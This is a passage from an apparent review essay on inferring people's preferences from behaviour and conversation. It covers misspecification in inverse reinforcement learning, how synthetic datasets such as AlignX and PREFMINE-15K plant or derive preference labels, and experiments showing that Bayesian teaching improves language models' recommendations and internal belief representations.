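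Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. They write that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will allow an observer to infer the rest. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and can't come from observation alone. People constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share many such assumptions. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a later post, argues that a simple assumption can pick out a complicated reward function.

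Language models have probably absorbed many of these assumptions, since human writing is full of people explaining what they and others want. This gives them an advantage over the observer in the theorem, who sees only behaviour. But when a model describes someone's preferences, part of the description comes from general assumptions about people, which may be wrong about that person.

### What happens when the assumption is wrong

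A *behavioural model* is an assumption about how people turn preferences into behaviour, and it is *misspecified* if that assumption is wrong. All simple behavioural models of humans are misspecified to some degree, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the preferences inferred from it are wrong too.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) compares the standard assumptions about how people's choices relate to their preferences. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, the method cannot safely tolerate any kind of departure from that assumption. It does much better if the observer assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to any number of options. Even if the user doesn't fit this model exactly, the observer can work out the user's best course of action under two modest conditions, that the user has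 some chance of taking any action and takes the best ones most often.

However, to recover how the user would rank every course of action, not just which is best, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the user's choices are. A description such as "cares about price twice as much as time" is a claim about the full ranking.

People's mistakes also tend to be systematic. A traveller who always forgets about baggage fees will keep booking flights with low fares and expensive bags. An observer who expects random mistakes would conclude that this person doesn't mind the fees. More data would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion, because the error never averages out.

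In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the errors can get on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true reward functions rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

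The bonuses in the recipe for Ana and Ben help explain this result. A reward function might give a bonus of 950 for entering a situation and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty is worth 950 at the time of entry, so the two cancel out. With a discount factor of 0.96, it is worth 960, which leaves a net loss of 10. If the preference of interest is worth only 1, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor produces an effect ten times as large.

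Few real preferences are likely to involve huge bonuses and charges that almost cancel. The theorems concern what an observer can guarantee in the worst case, and they don't show that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't among them. They still conclude that researchers should use these methods cautiously and check the inferred rewards carefully.

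### The same problem in real logs

Real logs make it easy to choose the wrong behavioural model because they leave out much of the context of each choice. For example, the observer inferred (1, 0.5) from the three flight bookings only by assuming that one person saw both flights each time and was choosing for themselves.

**Options the user never saw.** Suppose the slower, cheaper flight in the third choice was on the second page of results, and the user never got that far. A (1, 0) user, who cares only about price, would then have booked the fast flight because it was the cheapest one they saw. An observer who thinks the user saw both flights will wrongly conclude that they wanted to save time. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors about which options people had, and Skalse and Abate describe the effects of such errors as catastrophic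 in some cases. Recording what appeared on the screen would help, although people also overlook things in front of them.

**Shared accounts.** Suppose a couple share the account. One partner cares only about money, (1, 0), and made the first two bookings. The other cares only about time, (0, 1), and made the third. Elimination still leaves (1, 0.5), which fits all three bookings but is neither partner's preference. The method gives no warning because none of the 25 candidates represents two people. Further bookings would probably produce a conflict eventually, but an observer who expects users to make mistakes might dismiss it as noise.

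Many travel sites can list the cheapest flight first. When they do, a user who looks for the lowest price and a user who always clicks the top result out of habit will make the same bookings. The habitual user is a milder and more realistic version of the planner that ignores rewards. Sorting the flights by departure time would distinguish the two users, and so would checking whether they ever scroll down.

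An assistant could also have made the same three bookings for a manager, following a company rule about cost and the manager's request to be home by dinner. As in the golf example, the bookings would then reveal little about the assistant's own tastes. The assistant's own holiday bookings would reveal more, but they will never appear in the log of a work-only account.

In chat logs, the words people use can add information that their choices lack. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The booking alone might suggest that the user likes expensive JetBlue flights. But the user named the airline instead of saying "the expensive flight", which suggests that the airline matters more to them. They may still prefer cheap flights when everything else is equal. This inference assumes that people tend to mention what they care about,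 but a user might say "JetBlue" only because it is the quickest way to point to one flight out of three.

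## How synthetic training data for preference inference are made

To train a model to infer preferences, developers need many logs, each paired with a *label*, the preference that the model should infer from it. A log usually fits several preferences, so the label has to come from another source. Developers can choose a preference and have a model write behaviour that hints at it, take a choice and have a model write a reason for it, or compute choices from numbers. These methods can produce examples that look much the same, but what the label describes depends on the method.

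### Planting a preference and hinting at it

*From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, includes the instructions it gave to the model that wrote its data. That model writes a whole conversation between a user and ChatGPT, working from a list of hidden preferences:

1. The user opens with a task and reveals no preferences.
2. ChatGPT writes a first draft.
3. In each later turn, the user hints at one to three of the preferences without ever stating them. The user gives direct commands and doesn't ask polite questions.
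4. ChatGPT keeps revising until the last draft satisfies every preference on the list.

The label is the hidden list of preferences, so it is a fact about the instructions. This user's preferences are certain because the list is all there is to know about the user.

A label can be certain even if the log doesn't support it. If the list includes a preference for formal language but the conversation never touches on tone, a model trained on this example would learn to make claims without evidence. To prevent this, the instructions require every preference to appear concretely somewhere in the dialogue, but that can make the task too easy. Since the last draft satisfies the whole list, a model could learn to describe that draft and ignore the user. The model writing the ChatGPT character's lines has access to the preferences, even though the character isn't supposed to know them. This is a form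 of *leakage*, in which the evidence gives away the answer in a way that real evidence would not.

PREFMINE-15K is a dataset of about 15,000 examples for training models to infer preferences from chats. Each example contains a log of earlier conversations, a new request, and a short statement of the preference that applies to the request. The prompt follows the format of the CUPID test by Kim and colleagues. In one example, the user wants Fortune 500 case studies for a storytelling session with senior executives in an earlier conversation, and the new request is for a script that introduces storytelling to new hires. The labeled preference is to use early-stage startups as examples and avoid Fortune 500 case studies, so a model that carried over the preference from the executives' session would be wrong.

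The logs in PREFMINE-15K were made by combining and rewriting material from several existing datasets, one of which contains real chatbot conversations. An example may therefore include real people's words, but its label describes a user put together for the dataset.

*PREFINFER*, a small model trained on this dataset, comes with a worked example from another source. A user picks an in-person language course and says online options don't appeal. When the user later asks about data analytics courses, the model infers that they prefer in-person learning and dislike online learning. This is a reasonable guess, though someone might want a classroom for practising French and be happy to learn data analytics from videos. The inference is also easy because the assistant in the log has already remarked on the user's preference for "traditional, in-person learning environments", a phrase the model's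 answer repeats word for word.

A preference written into an invented person's profile may not become a label. In the Alexa project, Parveen and colleagues used a model to extract the labels from each conversation, rather than taking them from the profile. Their published example is a social worker in Seattle who enjoys indie concerts and cares about sustainability. In the conversation, she asks for comfortable work shoes that aren't too expensive and says she prefers environmentally responsible companies. The extracted labels include "prefers eco brands", which matches her profile, and "budget-conscious shopper", which does not appear in the profile's summary. They don't include her interest in concerts.

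Extracting the labels from the conversation makes sense for training, because a model shouldn't have to guess someone's taste in music from a request for shoes. But a label such as "budget-conscious shopper" then records what the extracting model concluded from the conversation, which could be wrong about the invented user.

### Taking a choice and writing the reason

Many existing datasets record which of two answers people preferred, but not why. *Abductive* reasoning works backwards from an outcome to something that would explain it. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, used it to add reasons to these datasets:

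1. Take a question and two answers, one that people chose and one that they rejected.
2. Ask a model for a one-sentence *persona*, a description of a user who would prefer the chosen answer. The persona must describe general characteristics and must not copy phrases from the question or answers.
3. Swap the two answers and ask for a persona who would prefer the rejected one.

One question is whether brownies are acceptable for a school cake drive. The chosen answer is yes, and the rejected answer adds that the brownies may need individual packaging. For the chosen answer, the model describes a user who values simplicity, and for the rejected one, a practical user who wants to know about logistics.

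To check the personas, Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-4o each persona and both answers and asked which answer suited that user better. For personas written by Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time. Accuracy was only about 6 percentage points higher for personas based on chosen answers than for those based on rejected answers. A doctoral student who rated 80 of the personas found both kinds plausible but thought those based on rejected answers would apply to fewer people.

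This is useful for training a chatbot to serve many kinds of users, which was the study's purpose. Ten computer science students wrote their own personas and found that a model trained this way followed those personas better than one trained without personas. But the same results show why a written reason is weak evidence about the person who made the choice. A model that can explain either choice almost equally well would have produced a convincing persona whichever answer the person had picked. The person who approved the short answer about brownies may have valued simplicity, known that the school provides packaging, or been in a hurry. The label shows what a model rates as a good explanation, and it is a *rationalisation* if the evidence doesn't support that explanation.

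The same approach works with whole conversations. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to extract any preferences from short stretches of dialogue, along with the condition under which each applies. This produced 564,423 training examples for a much smaller model. GPT-5.1 found no preference in about two thirds of them, and the researchers kept these so that the smaller model would learn when not to infer a preference. Allowing this answer removes the pressure to find a reason in every log. Even when the conversations are real, the labels record what GPT-5.1 inferred, which may differ from what the users prefer.

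### Computing choices from numbers

Developers can also skip the writing and have a program make the choices. Suppose a simulated user gives brevity a weight of 1 and humour a weight of −0.5. Answer A scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.8 for humour, so its value is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Answer B scores 0.3 for brevity and 0 for humour, so its value is 0.3. The difference is 0.2, so under the Bradley-Terry model the user picks A about 55% of the time. The program uses a random number to pick an answer with these odds, records the choice, and repeats the process for the next pair.

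Here the label is an exact fact about the program's settings. A researcher can also compute how the user would choose between any two answers that were not in the log. An observer who concluded from a choice of A that the user enjoys jokes would still be wrong, since the user picks A despite the humour.

The exactness depends on the scores as well as the weights. A program can measure brevity by counting words, but scoring humour probably requires a model, so a simulated user who dislikes humour would dislike whatever that model rates as funny.

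*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions in which the hidden weights drift as the context changes, and the program making the decisions has to keep track of them. Dai's *PersonalizedRouter* studies systems that choose which of ten language models should answer a user's question. It simulated 1,000 users in two ways, one based on trade-offs between cost and efficiency and the other on the verdicts of a judge model. The new method beat the best existing ones by 16% with one kind of simulated user and by 60% with the other. The apparent size of an improvement can therefore depend heavily on how researchers simulate the users.

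### The case for using synthetic data

One advantage of synthetic data is that researchers can vary how a person reveals a preference while keeping the preference the same. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) uses 50 invented people with 20 preferences each, and has three versions of the conversation that reveals each preference. In the least explicit version, no single remark reveals the preference, so a model must infer it from a pattern of behaviour. The test questions are the same for all three versions, so a difference in accuracy probably comes from how the person expressed the preference. Researchers could hardly do this with real people, who would have to reveal the same preference for the first time in three different ways.

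Researchers know the right answer only when they plant a preference or compute the choices. When a reason is written after the choice, they have no independent answer to check against.

Besides protecting privacy, synthetic data can cover interests that rarely appear in real logs. A voice assistant's logs, for example, may contain thousands of requests for timers and hardly any about philosophy. Parveen and colleagues sampled topics from a tree of more than 1,800 interests, and their synthetic conversations covered 31% more categories of interest than the real ones did.

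Developers who invent users may invent people who don't resemble the ones they will serve. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that 43% targeted a "general population" without being more specific, and that only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative. The known preferences of unrepresentative personas can still help to compare two methods, but they are weak evidence of how well either method will work in practice.

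### How AlignX builds its users

AlignX, one of the largest datasets in this field, is harder to classify because it starts with real comments. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, created 1,311,622 examples, of which about 93% come from the discussion site Reddit. The rest come from existing datasets about qualities such as safety and helpfulness. The text is mostly human, but the Reddit "users" are not people whose behaviour anyone recorded. The pipeline builds each one as follows:

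1. **Rate the replies.** A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, reads every reply to a post and rates it on 90 dimensions. They include personality traits such as agreeableness, psychological needs such as autonomy, and interests such as camping and weddings. Each rating has three possible levels.
2. **Pick two replies.** Software sorts the replies into three groups with similar ratings. It picks two groups at random and then a random reply from each. One of these becomes the "preferred" reply and the other the "rejected" reply.
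3. **Work out the preference.** If the preferred reply has a higher rating on a dimension, the user's preference on it is positive. If the rating is lower, the preference is negative, and if the ratings are equal, it is neutral.
4. **Assemble the behaviour.** The pipeline looks through other posts for replies that resemble the preferred one and collects 16 of them as comments the user "wrote". It also collects 16 pairs of replies that resemble the original pair, as choices the user "made".
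5. **Write a description.** The same Qwen model reads the preferred and rejected replies and describes a person who would prefer the first and dislike the second.

In the Reddit part of AlignX, software chose at random which reply to label as preferred. Li and colleagues present this as a protection against bias, because the language model doesn't decide which reply is better. But no person made the comparison either, so the label doesn't reflect a human preference.

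Li and colleagues discard usernames and other identifiers to protect privacy, and the algorithm chooses comments by their ratings, regardless of who wrote them. One "user" can therefore combine comments by 16 different people, and the 16 pairs can involve up to 32 more. Keeping the identifiers would have let the researchers follow a single writer across posts, but it would have reduced that writer's privacy.

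The threshold for resemblance is also fairly loose. Because of how the pipeline encodes the ratings, its similarity score equals the share of dimensions on which two replies have the same rating. The score must exceed 0.6, so 55 matches out of 90 are enough. "Can't tell" is a possible rating, so two replies about potty training could match on camping, weddings, investment and many other dimensions because neither reveals anything about them. The evidence and the designated preference must also agree on at least one dimension where the preference isn't neutral.

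Two assumptions connect these ratings to preferences. The first is that people prefer replies like the ones they write, which may be false of someone who enjoys being sarcastic but wants sympathy when their own child is ill. The second is that what a comment suggests about its writer also holds for a reader who prefers it. The ratings describe the commenter, and one example in the prompt rates a crude joke as a sign of high extraversion. If that joke becomes the preferred reply, the pipeline can record high extraversion as part of the reader's preferences, even though quiet people also like jokes.

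The written descriptions contain further guesses. In the example that Li and colleagues give the model to imitate, someone complains that it is hard to find a decent job and move out of their parents' house. The example pairs this complaint with a description of a well-educated founder of a tech startup, although neither reply mentions a startup.

Li and colleagues describe the personas as "inferred proxies", not "verified self-reports", and say their goal is to extract coherent patterns of preference rather than to recover facts about people. They call AlignX a testbed and acknowledge that it contains little real interaction between users and language models. It would be a mistake to treat a high score on AlignX as evidence that a model understands real users.

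### What the AlignX results measure

Li and colleagues trained two versions of a model on AlignX. One answers directly from the evidence about a user. The other first infers a direction on each of the 90 dimensions, turns these directions into a short text such as "Low Agreeableness, Concise communication style", and answers from that text. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the trained model favours the designated reply over the other more strongly than the original model did. A model that learned nothing would score about 50%.

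| Evidence about the user | Direct version | Version that infers directions first |
|---|---|---|
| Four comments | 59.63% | 57.83% |
| Four pairs of replies | 58.48% | 59.66% |
| Written description | 91.44% | 88.46% |
| Mixed evidence | 75.19% | 71.10% |
| Reference directions supplied | Not tested | 91.36% |

Li and colleagues conclude that behaviour is harder to interpret than descriptions, which contain clearer signals. The descriptions are clearer because the model that wrote them had already seen both replies and knew which one was "preferred". The test then asks which of these two replies the described person would prefer. The description therefore leaks the answer directly, and the 91% mostly measures whether the model can match a description to the text it came from.

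Three ordinary chatbots that received the same descriptions, without being trained on AlignX, scored between 48% and 52% on this measure, so training clearly taught the model to use a description of a user. That is valuable when the user has written the description, but accuracy at inferring preferences from behaviour is closer to 60%. More examples of behaviour didn't help much either. With 16 examples instead of four, the version that infers directions reached 59.31% after training on 7% of the data.

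Balepur and colleagues warned that a persona based on the answers in a test question can leak information about those answers, so they also tested their models with personas borrowed from the most similar question in the training data. In all six settings, the combined gain in quality and personalisation was smaller with the borrowed personas. In one setting it fell from 32.9 to 9.6. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, since borrowed personas may also fit the new questions less well.

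The rise from 71.10% to 91.36% in AlignX came from giving the model the reference directions, which Li and colleagues call "golden", in place of the ones it had inferred. They conclude that the bottleneck is inferring preferences rather than generating a suitable answer. The result does show that the model follows directions well. But the reference directions come from comparing the ratings of the two replies in the test question, so supplying them tells the model how the preferred reply differs from the rejected one. The user's comments may not contain this information, so even a model that inferred everything it could from them might score well below 91%.

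The inferred directions also contain many false positives. The positive preferences assigned by the inferring model matched the reference only 36% of the time, and the negative ones matched 42% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to report weak preferences where "neutral" would be correct. A model that did this with a real user would produce a long, specific description in which most claims were unsupported.

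To check the labels, Li and colleagues had four people annotate 500 randomly chosen examples. The language model's labels matched the annotators' consensus 85.07% of the time, while agreement among the annotators was 90.37%. The annotators also gave the written descriptions an average of 8.82 out of 10 for qualities such as consistency and groundedness. These results are good evidence that the labels describe the difference between two replies much as a human reader would, but they can't show that a user held the preference, because there was no user to ask.

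Other results suggest that the models learn something more general from the training. When Li and colleagues reversed the preferences in the evidence, the two trained versions switched to the other reply in 37% and 51% of cases, compared with at most 8% for the untrained chatbots, so the trained models respond to the evidence and don't just favour one style. They also did well on P-SOUPS, an outside test of preferences about expertise, detail and style.

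The results were more mixed on PRISM, a collection of preferences from real people using chatbots. The direct version scored 76.69% after training on 7% of AlignX, but only 68.17% after training on all of it. Li and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting, or learning patterns specific to the training data. They also note that many of the choices in PRISM reflect qualities that most people like, such as friendliness, so even the higher score may have little to do with understanding individuals. Other researchers now use AlignX as a test too, including Liu and colleagues, who use it to evaluate their model that writes text summaries of users.

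### When related models write and read the log

In AlignX, Qwen2.5-14B rates the replies, writes the descriptions, and infers the directions for one of the two trained versions. If it tends to interpret sarcasm as a sign of low agreeableness, it will do so both when it rates a sarcastic reply for the dataset and when it later infers a direction from the user's sarcastic comments. The inference will then match the label even if sarcasm has nothing to do with agreeableness.

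If one model writes the behaviour and the same model or a closely related one infers the preference, the inference may succeed because of conventions they share. This is the *shared-author problem*. For example, a model writing dialogue for a thrifty user will probably have the user ask for something "not too expensive", as the social worker in Seattle did. Another model can easily infer thrift from that line, because it would have written the same one. A real thrifty person might keep wearing their old shoes and never mention prices to an assistant.

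The structure of the conversations can cause the same problem. In the data for *From Profiling to Synthesis*, every user responds to the first draft by bringing up preferences, one to three at a time, until the assistant has satisfied them all. A model trained on such conversations could learn to treat whatever the user says after the first draft as a sign of a lasting preference. Real users often accept a mediocre draft, fix it themselves or give up, and some of their corrections concern only the task at hand. The label is still correct for the simulated user, but it is a mistake to assume that real people reveal their preferences in the same way.

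Using a model from another company is a partial check. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel 100 examples from AlignX, 85% of its labels agreed with Qwen's. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* replaced its judge, an OpenAI model, with one from Alibaba. Over 10,000 paired judgements, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.81 and ranked the tested models in almost the same order. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks. They are less useful for detecting conventions that most language models share from being trained on much of the same text.

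Conventions can also be correct. People who ask for inexpensive shoes are often watching their budget, and language models learned this association from human writing. The annotators' agreement with the labels in AlignX suggests that people share many of its conventions.

The best evidence here that synthetic training can teach more than the writing model's own conventions comes from the Alexa test on real customer data, where training on data about invented users worked better than training on data about real ones. Parveen and colleagues showed the writing model examples of real requests and matched the strength of the users' likes and dislikes to statistics from real use, which may have made the conversations less artificial. However, language models also helped score the results. When people checked the precision judgements, their agreement with the judge was 0.62, where 0 is chance and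 1 is perfect. The judge could therefore still have favoured interests that another language model would rate as plausible.

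## Recovery in simulated users and what carries over to real ones

When a program computes a simulated user's choices from numerical preferences, researchers know both those preferences and the best guess anyone could make about them from the choices. This helps researchers tell whether a model failed because it reasoned badly about the choices or because the choices didn't contain enough information.

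*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' flight game. Each flight has four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each simulated user has a fixed weight on each feature, chosen from the same five values as before. This makes 624 possible users, excluding one who cares about nothing. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights and recommends one, and the user then reveals which one they prefer. After every round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it whether it was right.

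### The best possible guess

The standard of comparison is a small program, the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it updates the probability of every candidate with Bayes' rule:

q_new(θ) = p(choice | θ, options) × q_old(θ) / p(choice | options)

Here θ is a candidate set of weights, and q_old and q_new are its probabilities before and after the choice. The first term on the right is 1 if a user with those weights would have made that choice, and 0 otherwise. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

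This is the same process of elimination as in the earlier example with two features, money saved and time saved. After two bookings, four candidates remain, each with a probability of one in four: (1, −0.5), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). To recommend a flight, the Bayesian Assistant averages the candidates' weights according to their probabilities, which gives 0.875 for money and 0 for time. It therefore recommends the slow, slightly cheaper flight in the third choice, but the user, whose weights are (1, 0.5), books the fast one.

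The recommendation was wrong but reasonable, since three of the four remaining candidates would have taken the slow flight. In the full game, the Bayesian Assistant, an ideal observer, picks the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random choice.

None of the language models came close to this without special training. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small model, scored 37% after both one round and five. Giving it thirty rounds or asking it to reason step by step didn't help. The best of the eight models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 51%. Qiu and colleagues also had 720 people play the assistant, and these participants finished at 47%. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to today's models. The results about training are more likely to hold for newer models.

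### Why uncertain guesses taught more than true answers

Qiu and colleagues trained three small models in two ways. In one set of conversations, an "oracle" assistant always recommended the flight that the user wanted. In the other, the recommendations came from the Bayesian Assistant, mistakes included. Each set contained 6,240 conversations, ten for every possible user. The results for Gemma were:

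| Task | Before training | Trained on the user's true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping) |

The example with two features suggests why a teacher that is often wrong does better than one that is always right. Four different users would have made the same first two bookings, but three of them would then take the slow flight and one would take the fast flight. If a model trains on the users' true choices, the same log is followed by "slow" in some conversations and "fast" in others, and nothing in the log explains the difference. The Bayesian Assistant's guess after that log is always "slow", so a model that trains on its guesses gets consistent examples.

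The problem is worst in the first round, when the oracle recommends the right flight to a user who hasn't done anything yet. The recommendation matches the user's preferences, but nothing in the log supports it. The same thing happens when a planted preference never comes up in a conversation.

In principle, a model could learn the same thing from the true choices. With enough conversations, it would learn that "slow" follows this log three times out of four and would recommend the slow flight. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses allow it to learn this without the noise. However, Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement from training on more conversations, so a lack of data may not be the whole explanation.

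The researchers also tested two simpler explanations. One was that a few wrong answers help because they stop a model from memorising its training data. To check this, they made the oracle recommend a wrong flight at random 40% of the time, which is roughly how often the Bayesian Assistant is wrong over the five rounds. Gemma then reached only 45%, so the mistakes have to be sensible ones to help.

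The other possibility was that the Bayesian Assistant had an unfair advantage, because it correctly assumed that every kind of user was equally common. The researchers gave it different starting assumptions and retrained Gemma. When the Bayesian Assistant started with Gemma's own assumptions about travellers, the retrained model reached 71%. With the opposite assumptions, the retrained model reached 66%, which is higher than the score of the model trained on true choices.

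The hotel and shopping results matter because the flight training covered all 624 possible users, so a model could have done well on flights by learning to recognise types of traveller. That would help much less with hotels, which differ in distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities. It would help even less with shopping, where the options are real products with a title and a long description, and a user might want a machine-washable shirt or a bed with drawers. The ideal guess is hard to compute in the shopping task because shoppers could want too many different things.

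Training on flights improved performance in both new settings for all three models. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the two kinds of training worked about equally well for shopping, at 66% and 69%. The shopping setting uses real products, but the shoppers are simulated by a program that picks their goals at random and scores each product by matching words in its description. So the results show that a skill learned on one kind of simulated user can carry over to another.

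### Whether the model knows what the user prefers

A model that recommends the right flight may not be able to say what the user likes. To check, Qiu and colleagues asked models directly, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They then fed the answers into the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule and counted how often the resulting choice matched the user's.

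For two of the models trained on Bayesian guesses, stated beliefs about the user gave the right flight nearly as often as the models' own recommendations did. Gemma's stated beliefs were right 72% of the time and its recommendations 76%, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 72% and 75%. But Qwen's stated beliefs gave the right flight only 36% of the time, although its recommendations were right 68% of the time. Training had greatly improved Qwen's predictions but barely changed its stated beliefs. A developer who looked only at its recommendations would conclude that it had learned what its users wanted, but a description of their preferences based on its stated beliefs would be almost useless.

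Before training, by contrast, Gemma could repeat information about the user but not act on it. When the researchers put the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user into its prompt, the accuracy of Gemma's stated beliefs rose from 48% to 62%, but the accuracy of its recommendations stayed at 38%. The quality of a model's recommendations is therefore weak evidence of whether it has understood a user or can describe them.

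Developers can train a model both to state a user's preferences and to make recommendations based on them. When Gemma learned only to state the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the user's preferences, its stated beliefs reached 79% accuracy, but its recommendations reached only 55%. Training on both tasks together gave 79% for stated beliefs and 78% for recommendations, close to the Bayesian Assistant's 81%.

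*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model to write down its beliefs before acting on them. In its film task, the user has eight hidden preference weights and answers each question by choosing between two films. A Bayesian teacher estimates the weights, assuming that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The model learns to write out the teacher's average estimate of each weight, then the value of every candidate film under those estimates, and then to recommend the film with the highest value. A reader can check whether the recommendation follows from the stated preferences, but the averages don't show how sure the teacher was.

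### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model's description of a user may differ from what its recommendations depend on. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, focusing on Gemma. They used the Bayesian Assistant, an ideal reasoner, as their standard, so their scores measure agreement with it and not with the user.

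The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the version trained on true choices.

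The researchers then used *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to estimate the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user's preference for each feature. They measured the gap between the probes' estimates and those beliefs with a statistic that is zero when the two match. Before the final choice, the gap was 0.25 for the version trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.40 for the version trained on true choices. A probe that treated every preference as equally likely would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and the untrained Gemma did no better. Both kinds of training therefore gave the model some representation of the user, and Bayesian training gave it a more accurate one.

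A probe can find information that the model never uses. To find out whether the beliefs affected the recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues changed them:

1. They collected 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident of a particular preference, such as a liking for long flights.
2. They averaged the model's internal activity across those conversations.
3. They blended this average into the model's activity during a new conversation.
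4. They checked whether the recommendation changed in the cases where the Bayesian Assistant's would have changed, and stayed the same in the others.

A model unaffected by the new belief would score 0.5. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77, and the version trained on true choices scored 0.52. Mixing in random activity had almost no effect, so the belief itself caused the difference.

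The researchers also swapped beliefs between the two versions. Giving the version trained on true choices the Bayesian-trained version's beliefs raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-trained version's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The first swap closed less than half of the gap between the versions, which suggests that they also differ in how well they use their beliefs. If they differed only in the quality of those beliefs, the swap should have closed the whole gap.

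In another experiment that supports this, Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule to the beliefs their probes had found. Agreement rose only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model, so that model was already using its beliefs about as well as it could. Agreement rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true choices, which means it had useful information about the user that it wasn't using in its recommendations.

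These experiments give the best evidence here that a language model can do more than imitate the right choices. The Bayesian-trained Gemma forms something like an estimate of the user's preferences and at least partly relies on it. But the researchers chose the layers and settings for the intervention by testing the Bayesian-trained version, which may have put the other version at a disadvantage. The result also varies between models, with some effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen, whose stated beliefs were so poor. Qwen may store its beliefs in a form that neither method could reach, or it may choose flights in some other way.

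### Recovering preferences written in words

Few real preferences consist of four numbers. CUPID, the test of contextual preferences by Kim and colleagues, uses written preferences, such as wanting instructions in "numbered micro-steps with verification points after each major section". The simulated user never states the preference directly. It rates each of the assistant's answers privately and complains about the faults until an answer earns 10 out of 10. Human annotators checked that the user's messages expressed each preference, and the researchers revised about 9% of the test cases by hand. A model's failure to infer a preference therefore can't be blamed on missing information in the log.

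GPT-4o scores an inferred preference by splitting it and the planted preference into separate requirements and comparing the two lists, with a partial match counting as half. Suppose the planted preference is for small steps, numbering, and checks after each section, and a model infers that the user wants small steps, numbering, a friendly tone, and diagrams. Two of the model's four claims are right, so its precision is 50%. The model found two of the three planted requirements, so its recall is 67%.

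The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. The weakest, Mistral 7B, averaged 26.9% and 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written most of the data, which could have given its successor an advantage, but Kim and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it.

Much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant conversations. Each history has eight earlier sessions, and only some involve the same person, place or activity as the new request. When the researchers kept only those sessions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recall rose to 84.5% and its precision to 69.6%, which means almost a third of what it claimed about the user was still wrong or irrelevant. The researchers also examined 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. For DeepSeek-R1, 86% of the errors came from using a preference that belonged to a different context. Llama 3.1 405B made this mistake less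 often, but half of its errors came from repeating information already in the request or guessing what anyone would want.

Most models did best when the user had changed their mind, although this ought to be harder than when the user was consistent. Kim and colleagues found that models focused most on the latest sessions, which show the current preference after a change of mind. Such a model would appear to follow changes in taste, but it could go wrong if the last few conversations were about something else.

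Kim and colleagues also had the models summarise each session first, much as a chatbot's memory does. This raised Mistral's score by 13 points but made little difference to the strongest models. The gain came mostly from recall, so the summaries helped models find more of the user's preferences but not leave out irrelevant ones.

When the researchers supplied the planted preference, the models used it well. A judge model gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers an average of 9.63 out of 10, compared with 7.16 when it had to work out the preference itself. In the flight task, by contrast, the untrained Gemma could not use the preferences in its prompt. Following a written instruction about style is much closer to what developers train chatbots to do than weighing four features of a flight.

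These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do considerably better. The distinction between finding a preference and knowing when it applies will still matter, because a longer history contains more preferences that a model could mistake for the relevant one.

### When the model can ask

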